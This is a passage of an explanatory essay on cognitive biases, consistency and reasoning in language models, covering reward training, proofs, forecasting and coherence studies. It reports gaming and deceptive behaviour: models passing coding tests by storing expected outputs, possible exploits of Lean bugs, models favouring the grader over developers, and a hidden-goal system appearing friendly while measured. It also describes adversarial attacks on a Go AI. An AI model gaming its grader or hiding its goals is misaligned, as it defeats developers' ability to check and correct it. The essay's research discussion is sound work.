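Fine-tuning can also bring out biases that psychologists first found in people. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak and colleagues, 2023) compared models with and without fine-tuning. One test measured how much extra weight models, like people, give to guaranteed outcomes, with zero meaning no bias. Three pretrained models scored between 0.00 and 0.09, and four fine-tuned ones between 0.17 and 0.67. The fine-tuned models were also more easily swayed by whether a conclusion was believable. In later work, Itzhak and colleagues traced such biases mainly to pretraining.

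The results were less clear for the decoy effect, in which adding an obviously worse option makes a similar but better one more popular. In one version of the test, only one of the four fine-tuned models showed a clear bias in the human direction. The models are all old, and much of their fine-tuning used examples of good replies instead of people's preferences, so the study can't show that approval caused the biases.

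The effects of approval may be easier to find in moral advice. *CogBias (2026)* defines omission bias as the tendency to judge harmful inaction less harshly than an equally harmful action. For example, a parent might refuse a vaccine that kills one child in a million even though the disease would kill ten. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that language models preferred inaction in moral dilemmas even more strongly than people did, and they linked this to fine-tuning. Raters and developers may blame a model more for recommending something harmful than for advising a user to do nothing, and training would then reward advice to do nothing.

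Whether the preference for inaction is an error depends on the model's values. Someone who believes that killing is worse than letting die can consistently prefer inaction, and the minimal account of rationality doesn't rule out that belief. But if a model's advice changes when the same dilemma is reworded, its choices are inconsistent whatever its moral views are.

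## What training on checkable answers and longer reasoning correct

When a program can check answers, developers can reward a model for being right even where most people are wrong. This could remove errors that pretraining and training on approval leave in place. But many important questions can't be checked this way, and better reasoning on checkable questions may not carry over to them.

### How the training works

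In one common method, the model writes several solutions to the same problem, and a program gives each a score of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose two of eight solutions are right, so the average score is 0.25. Each right solution scores 0.75 above the average, and each wrong one scores 0.25 below it. Training then adjusts the network to make the text of the right solutions more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these differences.

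The program checks only the answer, so every step in a correct solution gets the same credit, whether or not it helped. But over many thousands of problems, helpful steps, such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that isn't working, appear more often in correct solutions than in wrong ones, so the model learns to use them more.

On the bat-and-ball puzzle, a pretrained model that says "10 cents" 60% of the time, as the writers of its training text did, would get it right in about three of eight attempts. Training on the correct answer would raise that share until the model nearly always said 5 cents, no matter how many people make the mistake.

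The model learns only from problems that it sometimes solves. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, none scores above the average, so training has no better solution to reinforce. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has an 8% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, and a 47% chance in 64. More computation allows more attempts, so the model can learn from harder problems.

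People still choose the problems and often write the answers, and a model trained on an answer key with mistakes may learn the mistakes. Proof checkers depend much less on human judgment. In Lean, the best-known proof checker, a proof is written as code, and the program accepts it only if each step follows from the rules of logic and what came before.

### Machine-checked proofs

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results found by its models. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes them in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving a huge class of other difficult problems. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's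 models to prove a general form of the Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean.

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that it concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their definitions look almost the same. There are fast ways to calculate the determinant, but the models proved that any method for calculating the permanent using only addition and multiplication needs a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

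Some of the results contradict what experts believed. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out every operation if given the right outside help. Most researchers expected that it couldn't, but OpenAI's models proved that it can. AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain problems are. Aaronson then lowered his credence in P ≠ NP, the most famous open conjecture in computer science, from 97% to 95%, and raised it to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. A model that only predicted what mathematicians would write would have given the answers experts expected, so these results are strong evidence that AI reasoning can go beyond imitating people.

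A checker also helps after training. A model that gets 99.9% of its steps right has a 37% chance of writing a 1,000-step proof without a mistake, but only about a 0.005% chance for a 10,000-step proof. If a checker rejects each faulty step, the model has to rewrite only about one step in a thousand. The proofs are therefore evidence of what a model can do with a checker, and a model working alone may be much less reliable. According to Aaronson, nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate by 20 November, but several results without one had been withdrawn.

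Lean also doesn't check how well a proof is explained. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist married to Aaronson, had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years. She told him that OpenAI's paper was so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help, and she found many of its citations irrelevant and confusing. The mathematics was correct, though, and she described its main construction as completely new.

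### Longer tasks and tasks without a checker

The research organisation METR estimates how long tasks take a skilled person, and defines an AI model's time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

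The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than their exact lengths. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's estimates of human times were all too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 10 hours could be about 4 or 23 hours.

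Equal proportional increases in the length of tasks AI can do, measured by how long they take people, also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take people 2 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore a much smaller achievement than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

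Progress on everyday research work is slower than these horizons suggest. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolated from METR's measure to calculate the length of task that AI should be able to complete 80% of the time. The result was 33 times the length OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times the length Google found. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, but real tasks also have vaguer instructions and less definite standards of success than test tasks.

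METR also set some tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at designing tests, since METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while the best models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. Models also did poorly at another task that depends on judgment, choosing between research proposals in *TASTE*.

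The gap has two plausible explanations. Training on checkable answers may improve mainly the skills it scores, or it may also improve judgment, but more slowly. METR's ratings support the second, although Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

### Whether more reasoning reduces bias

Psychologists often attribute biases to quick, intuitive thinking, which slower thought can correct. If written reasoning does the same for a language model, more of it should mean less bias. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this with 30 short stories about business decisions, five for each of six biases. Three of the biases are anchoring, framing and loss aversion. The others are:

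- **Escalation of commitment.** People continue with a failing project because they have already put money or effort into it.
- **Confirmation bias.** They favour evidence for what they already believe.
- **Availability.** They judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

Each story had a plain version and one designed to trigger the bias, and the model chose an answer from a scale of 7 or 11 options. The score for a story is the difference between the average answers to the two versions, divided by the length of the scale. It is positive if the model's answers moved in the direction people's answers usually do. If an anchor moved the average answer from option 4 to option 6 on the 11-option scale, the score would be 2/10, or 0.2.

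The seven models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Kraishan compared models that reason before answering with similar models that don't, or with the same model with reasoning switched off. Kraishan also varied the limit on how many tokens (small pieces of text) the reasoning models could use for reasoning. With ten attempts at each question, this took 12,350 calls to the models.

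Reasoning made no reliable difference. In all four companies' models the size of the bias was slightly larger with reasoning, by 0.031 on average, but a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Bias also didn't reliably fall in any model as it reasoned for longer. Averaged over all the models and settings, the scores were:

| Bias | Average score | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | Human direction in all seven models |
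| Framing | −0.336 | Opposite direction in all seven |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | Opposite direction in all seven |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | Opposite direction in all seven |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | Opposite direction in all seven |
| Availability | −0.035 | Opposite direction in six |

Each average comes from just five stories, so only the results for anchoring and framing were statistically reliable. Loss aversion had the largest average, but its results varied widely across the five stories.

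The resource-rational account holds that people anchor because they stop adjusting early to save effort. If these models anchored for the same reason, longer reasoning should have weakened the effect. It didn't, so their anchoring probably has another cause. They may have learned to treat a number in the question as a clue and never been penalised for it in their training on checkable answers.

Kraishan also asked models to repeat every number in the question before answering. This reduced anchoring on all five stories, but the average reduction was only 0.015, less than a tenth of the anchoring effect, and was not quite statistically significant. Kraishan contrasts this simple instruction with the failure of longer reasoning, but neither reduced anchoring much.

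The negative scores are harder to interpret. Kraishan counts any difference between the two versions as a bias because he takes them to contain the same relevant information. But he also suggests that the models answer the loss aversion stories as an agent that maximises expected value would. Such an agent would ignore an irrelevant change, so if he is right, the two versions differ in a relevant way and the models may have made no error. The framing result looks more like a real error. Models may have learned to correct for framing from all the writing about it, and then overcorrected, as they did when they recommended switching in the altered Monty Hall puzzle.

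The study tested only short reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 620 tokens, about a page, even when allowed 8,192. GPT-5.1 used about 117 whatever the limit, and the DeepSeek and Alibaba models largely ignored the limits and typically used between 1,000 and 1,700. The best current models are much stronger than the seven tested and can reason for far longer. Some earlier results also differ in part. Kraishan cites a study by Knipper and colleagues in which two reasoning models resisted framing better than other models, though they did no better on other biases. The evidence is therefore against assuming that a page of reasoning removes bias from business decisions, but we can learn little from it about what a stronger model could do with an hour of reasoning.

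Warning a model about a bias can make the bias worse. *CogBias* tested such warnings on three older models. The warnings greatly reduced the habit of picking whichever option came first, but slightly worsened biases such as anchoring. The researchers also found patterns in two of the models' internal activity that corresponded to the biases. Subtracting these patterns while the models were answering cut the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. One model's scores on tests of general ability hardly fell, but the other's fell by up to 19 percentage points when the researchers suppressed biases of judgment.

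### Forecasting

Forecasting real events requires judgment, and the forecasts can eventually be checked. Nobody can prove today who will win an election, but after the vote a forecast can be graded against the result, without relying on human opinion.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares AI systems with professional forecasters on the website Metaculus. Ten professionals formed one team and the ten best AI systems formed another. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened, averaged over the questions. Negative numbers mean that the professionals did better:

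| Tournament | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 is like giving a 49% chance to an event that then happens, where the professionals gave it 60%. A score of −0.26 is like giving it 59.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every AI system.

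This kind of score also penalises poor calibration. If an event happens in 70% of cases, a forecaster who always gives it 95% will score about 32 points per question less, on average, than one who gives it 70%. So the AI team could not have come so close to the professionals if it had been badly overconfident, unless it was much better than they were at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

Pooling forecasts helped only when the forecasters were good. A team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08, far below the best ten. Averaging can't remove errors that most of the systems share.

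Other comparisons give similar results. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI systems had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test. A year earlier, he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now works with a company that makes AI forecasters and has an interest in their success, but the ForecastBench scores don't depend on his opinion.

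The leading systems are mostly language models that specialist companies have equipped for forecasting. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. He adds that nobody yet knows how well AI does on less standard questions, such as how an election victory for the Democrats would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Events can't fully settle this question, because the Democrats either win or lose and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

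Forecasting is better evidence than the proofs for comparing the rationality of AI and humans. It requires weighing incomplete evidence, which people do badly in many of the psychologists' experiments, and professional forecasters are a much higher standard than students. An AI system that matches them is probably much better than most people at judging how likely the kinds of events they forecast are.

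### Training a norm in directly

Developers can also train a model to imitate a program that follows Bayes' rule, instead of rewarding right answers. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In their main task, a model recommended flights to a simulated customer without being told the customer's preferences. In each of five rounds, it was shown three flights, recommended one and was then told which one the customer wanted.

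An ideal assistant would learn about the customer from every choice. Suppose half of all customers care mainly about price and half mainly about speed. Offered a cheap, slow flight and a fast, expensive one, the price-focused customers pick the cheap flight 90% of the time and the speed-focused customers 20% of the time. After a customer picks the cheap flight once, the probability that they care mainly about price is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%, by Bayes' rule. A second such choice raises it to 95%. The models Qiu and colleagues tested learned something from the first round but improved little after that.

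They then trained some models to give the recommendation that turned out to be right, and others to imitate a program that applied Bayes' rule to the rounds so far. The models that imitated the program ended up better, even though it was often wrong in the early rounds, when it had little information about the customer. A plausible reason is that nobody could have worked out the right answer in the first round, so training on it teaches a model little about how to learn from evidence, whereas the program's guesses always followed from the evidence available.

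Although the models had trained only on flights, the skill carried over to recommending hotels and shopping for products online. This is encouraging because it suggests they had learned something about updating, not just facts about flights. But every task involved inferring a shopper's tastes from their choices, which is very different from working out what a positive mammogram means.

### Blind spots that a perfect checker misses

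Even a perfect checker can correct only the errors that come up in training. The Go program KataGo learned only by playing against itself, and the rules of Go determine exactly who won. It became far stronger than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, then trained a second program purely to beat KataGo. The second program won more than 97% of their games, even though human amateurs beat it easily.

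The attacker won mainly by letting KataGo form a ring of stones around one of its groups, then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo estimated that it was winning until just before it lost the whole ring, so its error was epistemic. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the trick and used it to beat superhuman Go programs without a computer's help.

Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. One added positions like these to KataGo's training, another repeatedly trained it against new attackers, and the third used a different kind of neural network. Some of the repaired programs resisted the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with variations on the ring.

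This is the kind of failure the mismatch theory predicts, and it is evidence against the hope that a system will quickly repair any weakness once someone points it out. It is more limited evidence about ordinary use, because few opponents spend weeks of computing time looking for one flaw. It matters most where somebody has a reason to look for flaws, as criminals would if an AI system approved payments.

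### Learning to please the grader

A model can also learn to satisfy the checker without doing the task. If a coding test tries only three inputs, a program can pass by storing the three right outputs, and training strengthens whatever led the model to write that program. Proof checkers are harder to exploit, but past bugs in Lean have allowed proofs that 0 = 1. Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's remaining bugs, though he sees no sign that any AI has done so.

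A model trained on many tasks might come to care about the grader's approval in general. Højmark and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, using versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it did. Versions from later in the run did what the grader wanted more often.

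If those versions aimed at reward, siding with the grader was not an error, because they had accurate beliefs about what the grader would reward and acted on them. Training on checkable answers can therefore make a model better at pursuing its goals while moving those goals away from the ones its developers intended. It can also hide the change, because a model that pursues reward and a model that tries to solve the problem will give the same answers wherever the checker is sound.

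## Whether choices and beliefs grow more consistent as models improve

Omohundro and Yudkowsky predicted that AI systems would become more consistent as they became more advanced, because inconsistency wastes resources. Researchers can now test this by comparing weaker language models with stronger ones. Stronger models tend to make more consistent choices and give more consistent probabilities, though even the best sometimes contradict themselves. It is much less clear whether their mistakes also become more consistent from one attempt to the next.

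### Choices from a budget

Economists can test whether choices are consistent without knowing what the chooser wants. Suppose a shopper spends $12 a week on apples and bread:

| Week | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Basket bought | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 5 loaves | $9 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 5 apples, 2 loaves | $9 |

Each week the shopper could have bought the other week's basket for $3 less, and so seems to prefer the first basket in week 1 and the second in week 2. If the shopper always prefers more food to less, no fixed preferences can explain both purchases. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) explains Sydney Afriat's theorem that purchases free of such contradictions, including cycles of three or more purchases, always fit some utility function.

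The usual score for such data is the share of the budget at which the contradiction disappears, and consistent purchases score 1. In each week, the other week's basket cost $9 of the shopper's $12 budget, so the score here is 9/12, or 0.75.

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT models budgets to divide in four areas: risk, food, payments at different times, and sharing with another person. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes its own version of the risk task, in which the model divides 100 points between two accounts that convert points into money at different rates. Only one account, chosen at random, pays out. The rates change over 25 rounds.

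According to Andrews, GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. Its scores hardly changed when the researchers gave it a different age or gender, but they did depend on the wording of the choice. Andrews also cites a 2025 study by Wen in which telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made its choices much less consistent.

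A nearly perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because a model could get one by following a simple habit. For example, always spending half the budget on each good never produces inconsistent choices. Andrews notes that the tests used only two goods and fairly few budgets, and expects harder versions to reveal more.

### Preferences between outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested a much wider range of preferences. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a kayak and global poverty falling by 10%. They put most questions to a model ten times and presented the options in both orders. They then fitted a formula in which each outcome x has an average utility μ that varies from one answer to the next with variance σ²:

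P(model chooses x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal (bell-shaped) distribution. If two outcomes' averages differ by 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the outcome with the higher average about 84% of the time. The more accurately the formula predicts the model's choices, the closer those choices are to following a single ranking.

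The formula fitted larger models better, and larger models had fewer circular preferences. Choosing at random would produce circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but for the largest models the figure was below 1%. Larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option they ranked highest more than 60% of the time, which is well above chance, though many answers still didn't match the ranking.

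One result doesn't fit the prediction well. As models grew, their choices between money now and money later came closer to a "hyperbolic" pattern, which people also show. For example, someone might value a payment at its size divided by (1 + 0.1 × the number of months to wait). They value $1,400 in 18 months at $500 and $1,000 in 12 months at $455, so they plan to wait for the larger sum. A year later, the $1,000 is available immediately and the $1,400 is still six months away. They now value the $1,400 at only $875, so they take the $1,000. Economists usually count such a reversal as inconsistent. Mazeika and colleagues only compared delayed payments with $1,000 now, so they didn't observe a reversal, but their result suggests that scale can also make models more like people.

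### Order, wording and later criticism

A model's choice can also depend on how a question is laid out. The models in *CogBias*, for instance, tended to pick whichever option came first. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders, which removes the effect of order from the ranking but also hides its effect on individual choices. A model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent between all 500 outcomes, even though swapping the options changed every one of its choices.

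They also tried seven languages, typing errors, different phrasings and different labels for the options. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini ranked the outcomes similarly each time. This is good evidence that those two models have stable average preferences. It is weaker evidence that a single answer will reflect those preferences, and most users ask a question only once.

A model can also answer one kind of question consistently but contradict those answers when asked another kind. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny this preference when asked directly.

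Later results are mixed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the results of such tests vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. Andrews regards the strength of Mazeika and colleagues' finding as contested, and cites 2026 stress tests in which Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar found that a lot of incoherence remained.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026), by Tak and colleagues, tested whether models follow the four axioms behind expected utility. In Andrews's summary, violations were widespread, but models that reasoned for longer had far fewer. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar contrast in earlier work. Models chose almost entirely rationally when they wrote out their reasoning. When they didn't, they chose noisily and sometimes ignored the probabilities. In Kraishan's business stories, however, reasoning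 made no reliable difference to bias. A likely explanation is that a choice between gambles gives a model something to calculate, while most of those stories did not.

### Probabilities that have to add up

Costello and Watts tested people's beliefs against the rule that P(A) + P(B) must equal P(A and B) + P(A or B). Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow, 50% of high wind, 40% of both and 80% of at least one. The first two add up to 110% and the last two to 120%. If each ticket pays $100 when its event happens, a bookmaker could make a guaranteed $10 by buying the rain and wind tickets from the model for $110 and selling it the "both" and "at least one" tickets for $120.

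In 2024 Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths tested whether several families of language models followed the rules of probability and found systematic incoherence. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* compares this incoherence to people's. Daniel Paleka and colleagues (2025) tested models' forecasts of real events, checking, for example, whether a model's forecasts for an event and its opposite added up to 100%. They also measured how much the forecasts were guaranteed to improve if they were made consistent. Andrews reports that even models with extended reasoning were substantially inconsistent, and that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

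Andrews cites a study by Chandak and colleagues (2025) in which reinforcement learning on the outcomes of real events made a model's forecasts more consistent, although the training did not directly reward consistency. This supports Yudkowsky's version of the argument, in which rewarding results also removes inconsistencies.

### Seven current models

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested more recent models, and on a harder rule. In one problem, a model reads several sources' reports on whether a textile factory will close, along with how often each source has been right before. One source is the Vigoum Gazette, which may be careful or careless. The correct probability that the Gazette is careful is 25.8%. The factory has an 11.4% chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. The overall chance must therefore be:

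0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation so that a model could not adjust one answer to fit another. Potash then compared the model's overall estimate with the one its other answers implied. A model can pass this test with inaccurate numbers if they are consistent with each other.

He measured the gaps in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. He also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate gaps that changed with the wording from gaps that persisted:

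| Model | Average gap | Scatter from rewording | Persistent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

The last two columns come from a smaller set of questions and give extra weight to large gaps, so they can exceed the average.

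The two most consistent models gave answers that differed on average by less than 2 percentage points from what their other answers implied. Anthropic's large model, Opus 5.5, was about three times as consistent as its small one, Haiku 5.5, as predicted. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap. GLM's came mostly from variation between answers, which averaging several of them would reduce, but much of Gemini's remained however Potash phrased the question.

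All seven models were almost perfectly consistent on simple problems that stated every number. The gaps were largest when a claim had several linked parts and the evidence came in words such as "usually". On such problems the average gap was 0.80 for Haiku and 0.64 for Gemini. Haiku tended to rate the whole claim as more probable than its answers about the parts implied, much as people do in the feminist bank teller problem. Gemini tended to rate it as less probable, so the models don't all share the human error.

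Longer reasoning didn't make answers more consistent. The two most consistent models used about 400 and 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while three less consistent ones used between 4,400 and 7,200. A model's answers were also no more consistent when the wording of a question led it to reason longer.

Inconsistency was a useful warning of inaccuracy, since answers with large gaps were typically two to five times as far from the truth as answers with small ones. Part of this link is unavoidable, because when two answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. The study of economists who answered questions about the PSA test found no such link, but it compared one person with another, while Potash compared different answers by the same model.

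Potash didn't test people. Costello and Watts found that people's probabilities satisfy the addition rule almost exactly on average. This doesn't show that people are more coherent than the models, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out in an average, whereas Potash counted every gap at its full size.

Coherent probabilities help only if a model acts on them. Andrews cites experiments by Yamin and colleagues in which models' stated probabilities did not fully explain their decisions.

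### Mistakes that change between attempts

An agent that works for hours takes many steps, and it may go wrong in a different way each time. Hägele and colleagues studied this with error-incoherence, the share of total error that comes from variance. For a set of questions the formula is:

Error-incoherence = (sum of the variances) / (sum of the squared biases and variances)

When the outcome is pass or fail, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so a high figure can mean that a model usually succeeds. If a model passes a test in a fraction p of its attempts, its average squared error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which is p. A model that passes a test 90% of the time therefore has an error-incoherence of 0.9 on that test, and a model that never passes has an error-incoherence of 0.

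The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3 models at least 30 attempts at each question, in three areas:

- **Exams.** These were multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a set of hard science problems, and from MMLU.
- **Programming.** In SWE-bench, a model repairs faults in real software, and automatic tests check the result.
- **Safety.** The questions asked, for instance, how the model would respond to being disconnected. Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to one of these on almost every attempt.

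In all three, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Models reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, although the two halves were about equally accurate. Allowing models more reasoning slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, but this effect was much smaller than the difference between the halves.

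Model size had a less regular effect. Among the Qwen3 models, of up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones made fewer errors on every group of MMLU questions. Their remaining errors also became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

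The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point before they could reach it reliably. Random errors add up over a long series of steps unless something corrects them, which may explain why long tasks produce more variable results.

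Averaging several attempts is one way to reduce inconsistency. If the squared bias and the variance are both 50, averaging ten attempts cuts the variance to 5 and error-incoherence from 0.5 to about 0.09. But an agent that has already sent a payment cannot average it with other attempts. Averaging across different models also helps less than their number suggests, because they share many errors. In *Wavering Oracles*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) calculated that seven older models were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

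Hägele and colleagues also report a survey in which one group ranked 60 animals, well-known people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by how well a single consistent goal explained their behaviour. The more intelligent a thing seemed to the first group, the less coherent it seemed to the second. Only 11 people did the ranking, and they judged by reputation, so the survey can't establish whether people or AI models are more consistent.

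### Objections to the hot-mess study

The researchers took their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of an unintended goal. The forum essay *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* (2026) objects that error-incoherence is weak evidence about a model's goals. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of almost 1 but rarely goes wrong. A commenter on the essay added that in many games the best strategy is to choose at random, so a player with a fixed goal should vary its moves.

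Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the study, replied that a system secretly pursuing its own goal would keep producing the same unwanted outcome, which would count as bias. In a reply to another commenter, the essay's author argued that such a system might seem friendly while researchers were measuring it. That argument is persuasive because the study measured errors on questions that researchers chose, and a system hiding its goal could answer them as expected. Another co-author conceded that "coherence" was a confusing name for the measure. They also revised their summary to make clear that it describes only the share of error that comes from variance, not how total error changes as models improve.

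*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* challenges the result about reasoning length. Short arguments may make only one answer to a question look plausible, while longer arguments can make several look plausible. Answers reached through longer reasoning would then vary more because of the question, regardless of which model answered it. This could explain the result on the exam questions, and the study doesn't rule it out.

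Varied answers also need not be mistakes. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) points out that a consistent agent may answer differently when a question is ambiguous or when it has no preference between the options. The paper counted two answers as incompatible only if no single agent could sincerely hold both. By this measure, leading models did well, while models with narrow extra training often contradicted themselves.

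### Evidence from newer models

Developers have since replaced all the models in the hot-mess study with much stronger ones. Later evidence about how agents fail is mixed. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) supports gradual drift. In all 11 model families it covers, random variation led agents away from the sequence of steps that usually worked, and these departures built up over the task.

*MortarBench* (2026), which gave models two versions of the same mortgage problems, found more repetition. Google's Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to get one version wrong after getting the other wrong as after getting it right. The ratio was 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 3.0 for a model from Mistral. *MortarBench* attributes the overwhelming majority of errors to false beliefs rather than chance, but the ratios alone don't establish that. If a model fails 5% of the second versions after a right answer, it fails about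 54% after a wrong one at a ratio of 10.7, but only 15% at a ratio of 3.0.

*CLASHarness* (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on computer tasks with several checks each. Agents tended to either pass every check on a task or fail at least four, which suggests that they misunderstood whole tasks more often than they made isolated slips. The benchmark compared checks within a task, not repeated attempts at it, so an agent might misunderstand the same task differently the next time. People could more easily predict a mistake that an agent made every time, but averaging its attempts would not remove it.
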